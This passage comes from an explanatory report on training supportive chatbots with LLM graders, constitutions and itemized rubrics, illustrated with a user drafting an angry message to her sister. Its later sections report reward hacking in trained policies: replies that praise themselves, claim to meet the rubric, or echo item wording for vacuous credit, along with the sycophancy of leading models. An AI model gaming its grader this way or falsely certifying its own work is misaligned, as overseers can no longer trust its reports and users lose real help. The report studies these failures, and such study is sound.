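A grader could apply this to the quarrel by taking long-term interests to mean, above all, close relationships. An angry message can damage one for years, while waiting a night does very little harm. She has written three drafts in two weeks, which suggests that she hasn't worked out what she wants from her sister. The grader would prefer reply B because it points to the drafts and asks her what she wants, whereas A moves on to how to write the message.

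The grader could equally take long-term interests to mean her ability to speak up for herself. On that reading, the three drafts suggest that she keeps losing her nerve. The grader would then prefer A, because it helps her say what she has to say in a way her sister might listen to, while B's question gives her a reason to put the message off a fourth time.

Both readings fit the principle and treat the drafts as important. The second sentence doesn't help to choose between them, because neither reply flatters her. It would help to know how earlier quarrels ended, or what happened when she last kept quiet. If two weeks of messages don't contain that, the grader has to rely on an assumption about people in her position, and on some idea of whether a good life depends more on harmony or on independence. This is the dependence on training data that worried Kundu and colleagues.

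Human raters would have to make assumptions too, but a group of them would make different ones. A single grader is likely to make much the same assumption in every conversation, and training can amplify it. If the grader favors waiting in 70% of comparisons like this one, the preference model learns a score gap of 0.85 in favor of waiting, and the training algorithm then pushes the policy toward the higher score each time. The policy can end up favoring waiting almost every time, even for users who have already waited too long.

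The developer could add a sentence such as "Don't assume that avoiding conflict serves her." That would make the second reading more likely for this user, but it might harm another user whose message really would end a friendship. Each added sentence settles fewer cases than the one before, and enough of them turn the principle into a list.

### What developers do now

Anthropic has moved away from short standalone principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response (Fortune, 2026). According to *Claude's new constitution*, the company came to believe that models need to understand why it wants them to behave in certain ways. The company expects a model that knows the reasons to do better in new situations than one that mechanically follows specific rules.

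Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the longer document that replaced the list, also notes that relying on judgment makes it possible to adapt and weigh competing considerations, but "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". Anthropic considers clear rules most useful where mistakes would be severe, where individual judgment may not be robust enough, or where a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. It therefore keeps some absolute limits, including a ban on helping with biological weapons.

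These reasons are about how Claude, Anthropic's model, should act, and don't directly address how a grader should score. But *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic also uses the document in training, both to produce synthetic data and to rank responses.

One of Anthropic's three conditions favors judgment for a grader of personal conversation, and the other two favor rules. A poor reply about a family quarrel is seldom catastrophic, which favors judgment. But the grader in ESC-Judge did little better than guessing at whether a person was ready for insight, so its judgment there wasn't robust. Training also uses one grader to score a very large number of replies and reinforces whatever scores well, which resembles the manipulation that Anthropic wants firm commitments to prevent.

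Explaining a principle narrows its meaning but doesn't always settle a case. In *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (Axios, 2026), Amanda Askell, the constitution's primary author, said that people like being respected and like others to look out for them without being paternalistic. She added that saying something hard to hear can be a way of caring for someone. A grader with only these remarks could choose A because it respects the user's decision, or B because it looks out for her.

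A small research project shows in more detail how a document like the Model Spec, OpenAI's document about model behavior, can supply a reward. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model, to follow short constitutions of five rules each. They first taught the model the rules in two stages, using documents and example answers. They then trained it with GRPO for 60 steps, with rewards from a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that checked each answer against the constitution. The prompts mixed questions covered by one of the rules with mathematics, programming and general chat. The reward didn't cover the model's private reasoning.

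In this method, the judge checks answers directly against the constitution, whereas the 2022 method used a preference model between the constitution and the reward. A developer can therefore change the constitution without first collecting new comparisons. The rules in the experiment were fairly easy to check. One required the model to prefer six named cheeses, and a judge can see at once whether an answer does that. The judgment would be much harder if the constitution required whatever serves the user's long-term interests.

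### Scoring the whole conversation

The methods above usually score each reply separately. But suppose the chatbot has told the user every evening for two weeks to wait until morning to send the message. A grader might reasonably approve each reply, even though together they amount to advising her never to send it. A score for the whole conversation can reflect that pattern. It can also account for advice that contradicts what the chatbot said earlier, a good question asked before she had finished explaining, or a decision she finally reached.

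Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EmoLLM*, used a reward of this kind to train an eight-billion-parameter model for emotional support, technical help, medical consultation and academic peer review. The policy talked with a simulated user, played by GPT-5-mini, for up to eight turns. The published formula for the reward is:

reward = sum of the marks for each turn + λ × (final emotional state − initial emotional state)

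The weight λ sets how much the change in the user's predicted emotional state counts. A rise from 2 to 4 is a change of 2, whichever reply caused it.

The marks for each turn cover whether the reply is factually and logically consistent with the conversation, whether the model's written reasoning is coherent, and whether its prediction of the user's reaction is plausible, with a deduction for unnecessary reasoning. The model can plausibly predict a bad reaction, so only the last part of the formula directly rewards a better outcome for the user. That part enters the formula once per conversation, while the marks for each turn can enter eight times.

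The formula measures improvement, but in GRPO it works much like a score for the final mood. GRPO compares conversations that begin from the same situation, so the simulated user's initial state should be about the same in all of them, and subtracting the group's average reward removes its effect. Among conversations with equal marks for their turns, the one that leaves the user in the best mood gets the highest reward.

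In tests on everyday emotional situations, the predicted mood at the end of the conversation was 4.58 out of 5 with the starting model and 4.86 with the trained one. The average number of turns in successful conversations fell from 3.03 to 1.87. Language models again played the users and scored the results. In a small blinded check of 100 scenarios, Zhang and colleagues' model also ranked ahead of the starting model and a version trained by imitation. Zhang and colleagues tested the system with other components removed, but not without the reward for emotional change, so that reward's contribution is unknown.

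The sycophancy experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that a user's mood at the end of a conversation is also a poor measure of how much the conversation benefited them. A chatbot that told the user her sister was entirely to blame might score very well on the emotional part of this reward. The problem is what Zhang and colleagues chose to measure, and a developer could instead give the grader the whole conversation and the two-sentence principle about the user's long-term interests.

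Two difficulties would remain. Basic GRPO gives every word of a reply equal credit, and it could likewise give every turn equal credit, so filler on the seventh turn would be rewarded as much as a well-timed question on the second. The conversations being compared would also have to come from a simulated user, because a real user can go through the conversation only once. The simulator would have to predict how someone in the user's position would respond to being asked to wait, and the grader would score a conversation that includes that prediction.

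## Whether splitting the judgment makes scores more reliable

The principle about the user's long-term interests allowed two readings, which ranked replies A and B in opposite orders. A list of items seems less open to interpretation, because a grader has less to decide when it only checks whether a reply mentions outside support. Whether splitting the judgment into items makes scores more reliable depends partly on what "reliable" means.

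### Four things people call reliability

Suppose a grader gives reply B an 8. If it reads B again and returns a 6, its scores aren't repeatable. If another model with the same instructions returns a 4, the two graders disagree. If every model returns an 8 every time but experienced counselors would give B a 5, the graders disagree with experts. And if the counselors would also give B an 8 but the user would have been better off with A, the score isn't a valid measure of how much the conversation benefits the user.

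A score can pass one of these tests and fail the others. A grader that gives every reply a 7 is perfectly repeatable but doesn't distinguish good replies from bad ones. Developers can also make scores repeatable by turning off the randomness in a grader's output, but this doesn't correct its mistakes. A more informative test is to change something that shouldn't affect the score and see whether the score changes. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) reworded a rubric and reversed the order of its criteria. Scores tended to shift more for graders that worked directly from the rubric's text than for a system that first converted the rubric into a fixed checklist and then adjusted the scores to match human ones.

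Agreement with experts can mean agreeing on which reply is better or on the exact score. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so a grader that scores every reply one point too high trains the policy just as an accurate one would. Ranking errors, however, do distort training. The exact score matters when a developer publishes scores or sets a threshold below which a reply counts as unsafe.

Most of the studies in this section measure agreement with human labels. None tracked whether higher-scoring conversations left users better off, so they offer no direct evidence on whether the scores reflect benefit to the user.

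### The averaging argument

The usual case for splitting is statistical. Every mark contains some error, and errors that point in different directions partly cancel when a formula averages the marks. Let s² be the error variance of each item, which measures how widely its errors spread, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two items. The error variance of the average over k items is then

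variance = s² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If each item's error has variance s² and any two items' errors have correlation r, the average of k items has error variance rs² + (1 − r)s²/k. Only the second term shrinks as the list grows. With eight items and uncorrelated errors, the variance is 0.125s², an eighth of that of a single item. If r is 0.5, it is about 0.56s², so the eight items reduce the variance less than two independent ones would. Extending the list to 30 items, roughly the length of the medical rubrics that Yazdani and colleagues used, only lowers it to 0.52s². If all items share the same error, r is 1 and averaging does not reduce the variance.

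The same formula applies to asking for an overall score several times. Viswanathan and colleagues averaged 25 samples both with and without a checklist. Averaging reduces random variation, but if the grader has misunderstood the conversation, the misunderstanding will probably affect all 25 samples. Splitting therefore has a statistical advantage only if errors on different items are less correlated than errors on repeated answers to the same question. This is plausible when the items check unrelated facts, but in a supportive reply several items often depend on the same one or two sentences.

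*Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, used GPT-4o to mark replies to people in crisis on five yes-or-no items. One item requires the chatbot to check explicitly for risks such as suicide, and another requires it to refer the person to outside help. In a published case, a 13-year-old had described harming herself. The grader awarded the point for checking risk because the reply called her behavior a serious sign and suggested professional help, which the grader took as an indirect expression of concern. This was a generous reading, since the item requires an explicit check. The grader also awarded the referral point for the same suggestion, so one piece of advice counted toward two of the five points.

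### The halo effect

In psychology, a halo effect occurs when an overall impression influences the marks for separate qualities. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) studied this effect in 140 short English essays, nearly all by Asian learners. Eighty trained raters had given each essay an overall score and then ten separate scores, for traits such as complexity, logicality and willingness to communicate. The researchers kept the 12 raters whose scoring was consistent enough on every trait and combined their scores into a reference.

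These 12 raters agreed more closely on the overall score (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on any trait (0.41 to 0.54), so the narrower questions weren't easier to answer consistently. But these figures are for single marks, and the average of ten trait marks could be more reliable than one overall mark.

The reference scores for the three traits the researchers examined most closely correlated with the overall score at 0.98 to 0.99. Good writers tend to do well on most traits, which explains part of the correlation. The raters also gave the overall score first, which may have influenced the trait scores they gave afterward.

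When traits overlap this much, a grader can seem to measure a trait without distinguishing it from general quality. GPT-4.1's overall scores correlated at 0.92 with the human scores for logicality and 0.91 with the human scores for willingness to communicate. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 about each trait directly, the correlations were only 0.81 and 0.34. For two smaller models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, overall scores also correlated better with the human scores for willingness, but direct scores did slightly better for complexity and logicality.

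Bannò and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test, in which the grader has to identify the traits where a writer is weaker or stronger than their own average. On a measure where guessing would earn about 12 out of 100, GPT-4.1 scored 33.7 at finding weaknesses and 32.0 at finding strengths, compared with 31.4 and 34.6 for a single randomly chosen human rater. Two human raters together beat every model on average. The separate scores contained information about individual traits, but much less than one would expect from ten scores per essay.

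A rubric for supportive conversation could have the same problem. If a warm opening makes a grader more lenient on empathy, respect and safety, the scores on all three items share the same error. A developer who has expert marks for each item can check for this by measuring how strongly the grader's errors correlate across items.

### What to split

The most direct test of splitting the judgment is Zhang's (2026) *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*. The grader received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decided whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partially or not at all. A correct answer that left out part of the reference counted as partially supported.

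Zhang compared four designs, each using a single request to the grader:

- Claim by claim: the grader lists the claims in the candidate answer and checks each against the reference.
- Holistic: the grader considers correctness, completeness and unsupported detail together, with an instruction not to break up the answer.
- Reference first: the grader lists the claims in the reference and checks whether the candidate covers each one.
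- Both directions: the grader lists and checks the claims in both.

The questions came from three collections, 200 from each. ASQA has ambiguous questions whose reference answers cover several interpretations, QAMPARI has questions with many correct answers, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. Each question had two candidate answers. One was an exact copy of the reference, and the other contained half of the benchmark's listed answers for ASQA and QAMPARI, or a false answer for TruthfulQA. The table gives GPT-4.1's accuracy as a grader. The last column gives the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, as a measure of cost.

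| Design | ASQA | QAMPARI | TruthfulQA | Tokens per ASQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim | 56.5% | 92.8% | 97.8% | 475 |
| Holistic | 72.0% | 99.8% | 96.8% | 410 |
| Reference first | 93.3% | 99.5% | 97.3% | 526 |
| Both directions | 80.3% | 98.8% | 98.0% | 701 |

On ASQA, the holistic design was 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points more accurate than claim-by-claim checking with all four of Zhang's grader models. Nearly all the difference came from incomplete answers. GPT-4.1 recognized only 16% of them when checking claim by claim, because every claim in an incomplete answer can be true. Starting from the reference raised that to 87%. Across the three graders tested with this design, overall accuracy on ASQA was 12.5 to 21.3 points higher than with the holistic design, for about 28% more tokens. Checking in both directions used even more tokens and did worse than starting from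 the reference alone.

The ranking of the two designs reversed on TruthfulQA, where claim-by-claim checking was at least as accurate as the holistic design with all four graders. Its lead was at most 3.25 points and was statistically clear for only two of them. A misconception contradicts the reference, and checking each claim is a good way to find a contradiction.

The holistic instructions mentioned completeness and the main claim-by-claim instructions didn't, which could have explained the ASQA result. But in a smaller test on 50 answers, the holistic design still did better when the claim-by-claim instructions also asked for completeness. It also did better under three limits on how much the grader could write.

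Zhang then labeled 60 of the answers by hand and disagreed with the constructed labels on nine, all of them incomplete ASQA answers. One gave the date states ratified the 13th Amendment but left out when Congress passed it. Its constructed label was "partially supported", but Zhang considered it fully supported. Under these looser labels, claim-by-claim checking came first with all three graders tested, the holistic design second and the reference-first design last. Claim-by-claim checking led the holistic design by only one or two answers, and one person supplied the labels, so this is weak evidence about what people generally prefer. It does show that the best design can depend on the labeling standard, even for the same answers.

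A developer should therefore choose what to split based on what the score is meant to measure. If a grader splits reply A into separate pieces of advice, A passes because each piece is sensible, even though A ignores the three drafts. To notice the omission, the grader needs a list of what a reply in this conversation should cover. An itemized rubric is such a list, so it resembles the reference-first design more than the claim-by-claim one. It will catch omissions well if the list is right, but it will also penalize a short reply that leaves out items the user didn't need. For factual questions, a developer can check the list against a reference answer, but for the angry message the list is itself someone's judgment about what would help the user.

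### Essays and summaries

Essay scoring provides broader evidence, because human raters have for decades given essays either a single overall score or separate scores for each trait. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested five openly available models on three essay collections. They measured agreement with human scores by weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones and equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.60 on the collection with overall scores. Its best average kappas on the two collections with trait scores were 0.32 and 0.41.

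The essays, writers and score scales differed too, so this apparent advantage for holistic scoring may have other causes. The results within one collection are more informative. With short instructions, the model reached 0.57 on cohesion but only 0.20 on grammar, where it scored essays about a point lower than people did on a five-point scale. Its harshness was so consistent that five human-scored essays were usually enough to detect it. Giving the models the full rubric text improved their overall scores but usually made their trait scores worse. Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of several traits interfere with one another.

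GRPO would cancel out a grader's constant harshness on one trait, but not the effect of a narrow range of scores. With the full rubric, Llama's grammar scores spread only about half as widely as the human scores, so grammar would have about half the influence on a weighted sum that its official weight suggests. If a grader gives nearly every reply a 4 for empathy, doubling empathy's weight may have little effect.

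Hong and colleagues compared a direct overall score, a score for each trait, and a checklist on the same texts, which the essay study by Kucia and colleagues did not do. They used four graders and four collections of essays, summaries and sentences generated from data. Trait scores agreed best with people in eight of the 16 combinations of grader and collection, the checklist in five and the overall score in three. On ASAP 2.0, where Kucia and colleagues had found holistic scoring strong, trait scores did best with all four graders. The wording of the prompt may matter more than whether the judgment is split. On the same collection, Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.48 with an overall score and 0.49 with trait scores, both well below the 0.60 that Kucia and colleagues got from an overall score with a different prompt.

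Hong and colleagues also calibrated some of the scores, using 200 human-scored examples to learn a conversion from the grader's scale to the human one. The table shows weighted kappa with GPT-4o-mini as the grader.

| Texts | Overall score | Trait by trait | Checklist | Overall score, calibrated | Checklist, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 essays | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
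| Summaries (SummHF) | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Learner essays (DREsS) | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Sentences from data (WebNLG) | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

After calibration, the overall score and the checklist were almost equal on every collection. Much of the earlier gap seems to have come from how the grader used the scale rather than how well it understood the texts.

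The researchers' own system, RULERS, reached agreement of 0.71, 0.40, 0.53 and 0.61 on the four collections. It uses a fixed checklist, requires evidence from the text for its marks, and learns from human-scored examples how to combine several trait scores into a final score. Removing the evidence requirement lowered agreement on all four collections, by 0.02 to 0.05. RULERS may also have done well because its calibration used several trait scores instead of a single score. If so, splitting the judgment helps because human scores can show how much each part should count. Nobody has a comparable set of trusted scores for conversational benefit.

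### Better items and worse ones

The averaging argument depends on every item measuring something relevant. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report a test in which rubrics made graders less accurate. They used 350 pairs of replies from JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. GPT-4o picked the better reply 55.6% of the time without a rubric, but only 42.9% of the time when it first wrote a rubric from the prompt alone and then scored the replies on it. Llama 3.1 405B fell from 57.4% to 41.5%. With rubrics, both models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Shen and colleagues attribute the drops to generic items that add noise or distract the grader.

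GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 66.8% when it saw sample replies before writing the rubric, which fits the advantage that Viswanathan and colleagues found for candidate-based checklists. But with the same change, Llama's accuracy was 56.0%, slightly lower than without a rubric. On a larger set of preferences from ordinary chatbot users, both graders were slightly less accurate with rubrics written this way than with no rubric.

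The researchers' remedy, recursive rubric decomposition, starts with items based on eight sample replies. If more than two replies meet an item, a model breaks it into narrower ones. In the sister example, all four replies offer a concrete step, so the method would replace that item with something more specific, perhaps whether the step addresses her habit of drafting the message and not sending it. The method discards new items that overlap with existing ones or favor a weak model's replies over a strong model's. It stops after 15 rejected proposals. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from about seven items to about 20.

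The last step sets weights that account for correlation, so that three ways of asking about warmth don't count three times. Shen and colleagues justify these steps with an upper limit on the chance that the weighted total picks the worse reply:

P(wrong) ≤ exp(−½ × (weighted sum of edges)² / variance of the weighted errors)

An item's edge is how much better than chance it picks the preferred reply, scaled so that an item that is right 60% of the time has an edge of 0.2. If better replies tend to fail an item, its edge is negative and it shifts the total in favor of worse replies. The variance in the denominator grows when items share errors, as in the averaging formula.

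With the full method, GPT-4o reached 73.3% accuracy on JudgeBench and Llama reached 64.8%. Most of GPT-4o's gain over having no rubric came from seeing sample replies. Finer items and filtering, with equal weights, then raised its accuracy from 66.8% to 70.0%, and the special weights added another 3.3 points.

The filter needs care in personal conversations because it assumes that a stronger model's replies are better. Cheng and colleagues found that leading models affirm people's actions much more often than other people do. An item that rewards agreeing with the user might pass the filter because the stronger model agrees more smoothly. Narrower items can also make scores more precise while measuring something that doesn't benefit the user.

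### Graders and experts in mental-health conversation

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared model graders with experts on seven attributes of supportive replies. The study used 1,000 requests for help, each with one human reply and replies from nine language models. Three people with psychiatric training rated the replies from 1 to 5, and four models rated the same replies.

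The table gives the lowest and highest results among the four graders. Ranking agreement is high when a grader and the experts put the nine chatbots in a similar order, with similar gaps between the chatbots' scores. Level agreement is high only when they also give similar scores. Both have a maximum of 1.

| Attribute | Ranking agreement | Level agreement | Grader's average minus experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
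| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.39 to 0.74 | +0.43 to +0.75 |
| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | 0.18 to 0.81 | +0.03 to +0.40 |
| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.14 to 0.74 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 | +0.12 to +0.25 |

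The graders ranked the chatbots on empathy much as the experts did, but gave all of them higher scores. This agreement on ranking is uncertain because there were only nine chatbots, and the lower bounds of its 95% confidence intervals ranged from 0.33 to 0.48. On safety and relevance, the graders often disagreed with the experts even about the ranking.

The graders may be able to recognize danger despite the poor result on safety. The experts' average safety scores for the nine chatbots all lay between 4.46 and 4.96, so close that their order is hard to agree on. A test with more unsafe replies would better measure whether the graders can recognize them.

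These figures also come from each chatbot's average over 1,000 requests. Averaging removes most of the random error in the scores, but GRPO compares individual replies to a single request. A grader could rank chatbots well on empathy and still be poor at choosing between replies A and B. The study also covers only single replies, so it doesn't test judgments that depend on two weeks of conversation.

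Cai and colleagues compared scores for individual replies and directly tested the effect of splitting the judgment. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each answered 400 messages from people in crisis, and mental-health professionals scored the 800 replies on the five items. GPT-4o then graded the same replies in three ways.

| Method | Correlation with experts' totals | Same choice as experts between two replies, ties excluded |
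|---|---|---|
| One overall score from 0 to 5 | 0.27 | 84% |
| Five yes-or-no items | 0.15 | 60% |
| Five items, with examples of expert reasoning | 0.48 | 79% |

The experts' scores were totals of yes-or-no items, which should have favored an itemized grader. Yet splitting the judgment into items, with no other change, did worse than asking for an overall impression. The itemized grader improved greatly once its prompt included cases that psychologists had reasoned through step by step. The holistic grader received no such cases, so it's unclear whether the combination of items and examples mattered or whether the examples would have helped any grader. A single overall score was still the best method for picking the better of two replies, which is the task closest to what training requires.

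### Checklists and global ratings in clinical examinations

Medical schools have faced the same choice since the late 1970s, when they began to use objective structured clinical examinations. Students complete a series of practical tasks, often with actors as patients. An examiner scores them by ticking off actions on a checklist or by giving a global rating of the whole performance. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, a comparison of the two in Saudi examinations, says that checklists add objectivity but often don't show why a student did badly. Global ratings can capture more of the performance, but they leave more room for an examiner's bias.

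Checklists don't always produce consistent scores. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, a study of 144 candidates, the checklist had poor reliability and was the weakest part of the examination. Its scores correlated at only 0.19 with the global rating, compared with 0.85 for a nine-item scale of broader competencies. A noisy score can't correlate strongly with anything, so the 0.19 doesn't prove that the checklist measured a different skill. The 0.85 may also partly reflect a halo effect, in which examiners let one impression guide both ratings. The global rating did correlate modestly with a separate knowledge test, though, at 0.27, while the checklist's correlation of 0.14 was too small to distinguish from chance.

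Mahmoud (2023), in *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings*, writes that numerous studies suggest global or domain-based ratings may indicate competence better than checklists, although checklists remained the standard at his own hospital. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of heart ultrasound skills, also cites earlier research suggesting that experts' global ratings are better at tracking increasing competence. One plausible reason is that experienced doctors reach the diagnosis without asking every question on the list and lose points for those they skip. Reply B similarly lost points for omitting a stock phrase about her choice and a referral to a counselor.

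In the ultrasound study itself, by contrast, the checklist was more reliable than the global rating among 45 physicians, though both could distinguish levels of expertise. The researchers think the checklist may have been more reliable because they marked each item on a five-point scale instead of yes or no. They add that a global rating takes less time, so an examination could include more cases and raters, which would also improve reliability.

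The order of scoring can complicate comparisons between checklist scores and global ratings. *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine* (Read, Bell and colleagues, 2015) describes an examination in which raters filled in the checklist before giving their global rating, so the checklist may have shaped the overall judgment.

The favorable results for global ratings come mostly from examiners who could perform the task well themselves. Whether these results apply to a language model depends on whether it has comparable expertise. The grader in ESC-Judge seemed to lack that expertise when it judged readiness for insight.

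## How policies learn to echo items instead of meeting them

The agreement figures in the previous section come from replies by policies that had not been trained to score well with the grader. If certain wording leads the grader to mark an item as met, training makes that wording more likely, whether or not the reply meets the item. The result is criterion echoing, in which a reply repeats an item's words or claims to have met the item instead of meeting it.

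### Why items are easy to echo

Suppose the policy writes a fifth reply to the user with the angry message. Reply E follows the outline of reply A: "I acknowledge your feelings, and I fully respect your autonomy in this decision. I'd encourage you to take a concrete step that feels right for you, and outside support is available if you need it."

E does not help the user. A at least told her how to write the message, while E only mentions that concrete steps exist. But a grader that goes by wording could give E the same 12 out of 12 that A received, because E has a phrase for each of the four things the rubric rewards and makes no claim about the sister. A stricter grader would give E 7, withholding two points because E names no feelings and three because it offers no step.

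Separate items make echoing easier because each one is narrow, and a grader that marks one item at a time looks for whatever satisfies it. "I fully respect your autonomy" is five words long, fits almost any conversation and seldom loses points elsewhere. Asking what she wants her sister to do, as Reply B does, requires understanding two weeks of messages, and the question can be badly timed. A policy that tries both will often earn points more reliably with the stock phrase.

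The policy normally sees only the conversation and not the rubric, so it finds such phrases by trial and error. That should make a fixed list easier to echo than a prompt-specific one, because a phrase that earns points in one conversation will earn them in the next. Yuan and colleagues, for example, used the same five criteria for all their emotional-support conversations. But prompt-specific rubrics can also contain items that recur. Shan and Shao describe an item that requires the reply to recommend consulting a healthcare provider, which a policy can earn credit for by appending a boilerplate disclaimer. The item about outside support has the same weakness.

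The claims below about supportive conversation are mostly inference, because the training experiments in this section used medical, scientific and instruction-following prompts. The closest direct evidence concerns only the grader. In Cai and colleagues' study of crisis messages, GPT-4o credited a reply with an explicit risk check that the reply didn't contain. The reply didn't come from a policy trained on the rubric, but a policy trained with such a grader could learn that it doesn't need to ask about risk.

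Echoing an item earns credit only when the grader makes a mistake or the item is loosely worded. *CARE* (2026) distinguishes these loopholes from gaps, where the rubric has no item for a problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* similarly separates grader error from gaps.

### Repetition, self-praise and claims of compliance

Echoing covers several behaviors, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

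*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes training Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model, to follow complex instructions. The policy produced text that misled the grader by praising the reply or claiming that it complied with the instructions. The researchers added items against such text to the rubric.

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a physics example in which a response claimed to meet the rubric and received a perfect score. The task was to derive a probability distribution for particles that must stay a minimum distance apart. The excerpt from one trained policy's response describes a derivation without giving one, says the answer is at least 7,000 words long, and ends with "The response meets the rubric criteria." Another policy's response, which wrote out the sum and the distance constraint, scored 0.648.

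A reply can also get credit for an item by only mentioning its topic. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. One item requires the reply to ask where the patient lives. The reply only notes that guidelines differ between regions and gives no schedule, yet the grader marks the item as met. Fan and Yoon call this vacuous credit: a high mark for an item whose required information or action is entirely missing.

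| Behavior | What it might look like in the sister example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating an item's words | "I fully respect your autonomy." | No direct count |
| Self-praise | "This is a balanced and caring answer." | He and colleagues |
| Claiming compliance | "This reply respects your choice and offers a concrete step." | He and colleagues; Wang and colleagues |
| Talking about the subject | "Every family handles conflict differently." | Fan and Yoon |

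Literal repetition has the weakest support, since these studies didn't measure how much wording replies share with the items. In supportive conversation, it is also the hardest to distinguish from a genuine attempt to meet them. A physics reply either contains the derivation it claims to or doesn't. But telling someone that a decision is hers is one way of leaving it to her, so "I fully respect your autonomy" partly does what it describes. Whether the phrase helps depends on the rest of the reply, and it doesn't help if the next sentence pressures her to send the message.

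### Awards that survive the removal of their content

Fan and Yoon tested whether graders' credit for an item depends on the content the item requires. They took 1,000 replies judged correct during training and had GPT-5.5 edit each one twice. One edit removed everything that met a particular item and kept the generic statements. The other, a control, removed generic statements and kept the required content. Two graders then marked the original and edited replies, using the same prompt as in training. The table shows how often an item that earned credit in the original still earned it after the edit.

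| Grader | Required content removed | Generic statements removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

If awards depended on the required content, the first column would be close to zero. In the control, where the edit removed filler and left that content in place, 5% to 7% of awards disappeared. The share of awards lost was therefore only about 11 percentage points higher after removing required content than after removing filler with GPT-4o-mini, and about 25 points higher with GPT-5.4-mini.

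These percentages may be somewhat too high. If GPT-5.5 left a trace of the required content in some replies, the graders were right to keep those awards. The test also used edited replies, so it doesn't measure how often real ones receive vacuous credit. But it shows that a policy could drop the substance of a reply and still earn most of the points.

Fan and Yoon also trained an eight-billion-parameter model on health conversations with each of these graders. They compared the training reward with a stricter score on separate test prompts, which counted an item as met only if three stronger models all marked it as met. With both training graders, the reward rose while the stricter score fell.

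A single false award can matter a great deal in GRPO, because the method compares each reply with the rest of its group. Fan and Yoon report that correcting one such award can reverse the sign of a reply's advantage, though they don't say how often. Suppose the policy writes replies B, C, D and E, and the stricter grader scores them 8, 10, 6 and 7. Now suppose the grader mistakenly gives E the three points for a concrete step.

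| Reply | Correct total | Correct advantage | Total with one false award | Resulting advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 8 | +0.17 | 8 | −0.30 |
| C | 10 | +1.52 | 10 | +0.90 |
| D | 6 | −1.18 | 6 | −1.51 |
| E | 7 | −0.51 | 10 | +0.90 |

The update now makes E more likely instead of less likely. The mistake also affects B, even though B's own marks haven't changed. B was slightly above the group's average, but E's extra points raise that average above B's score, so training now discourages B, the reply that asked the user a real question.

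Random mistakes of this kind would partly cancel over many prompts, but a phrase that fools the grader causes the same mistake each time, so its effect accumulates.

### How often trained policies certify themselves

Wang and colleagues compared two policies over 600 steps of training on scientific questions, with rubric scores from Qwen3-32B as the reward. Both policies had first learned from a larger model that could see the rubric. One had imitated the larger model's finished replies, while the other had written its own replies and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each next word.

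The researchers searched the final replies for phrases that referred to the rubric or described the reply's own correctness, structure or length. They flagged 75.2% of replies from the policy that had begun with imitation and 1.7% from the other policy. They then had the same grader mark the flagged replies again, this time telling it not to give credit for claims alone. The first policy's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the second's from 0.894 to 0.889.

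The size of that drop may not be typical. In the paper's main comparison, the grader was GPT-4o-mini, which had to quote supporting text before it credited an item about content. Two policies of different sizes that had also begun with imitation still scored 0.682 and 0.815 on scientific questions. That comparison used a different grader and possibly different training checkpoints.

Since both policies trained on the same kind of rubric with the same grader, separate items can't be the whole explanation. GRPO can only reinforce phrases that the policy already writes at least sometimes. A policy trained to imitate replies written with a rubric in view may have learned to describe how it meets one, and the rewards would then reinforce that habit. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. A developer who trains a supportive chatbot on example conversations written to satisfy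 a rubric could run the same risk.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, compared policies trained from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with different rubric-based graders. Two of the graders, Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM, read a rubric and then pick the better of two replies without marking each item. The researchers' own grader, ReVeR, marks every item for one reply at a time and can run a short program to check things like word counts. Its two versions differ in how Liu and Wang trained the model that writes the rubrics.

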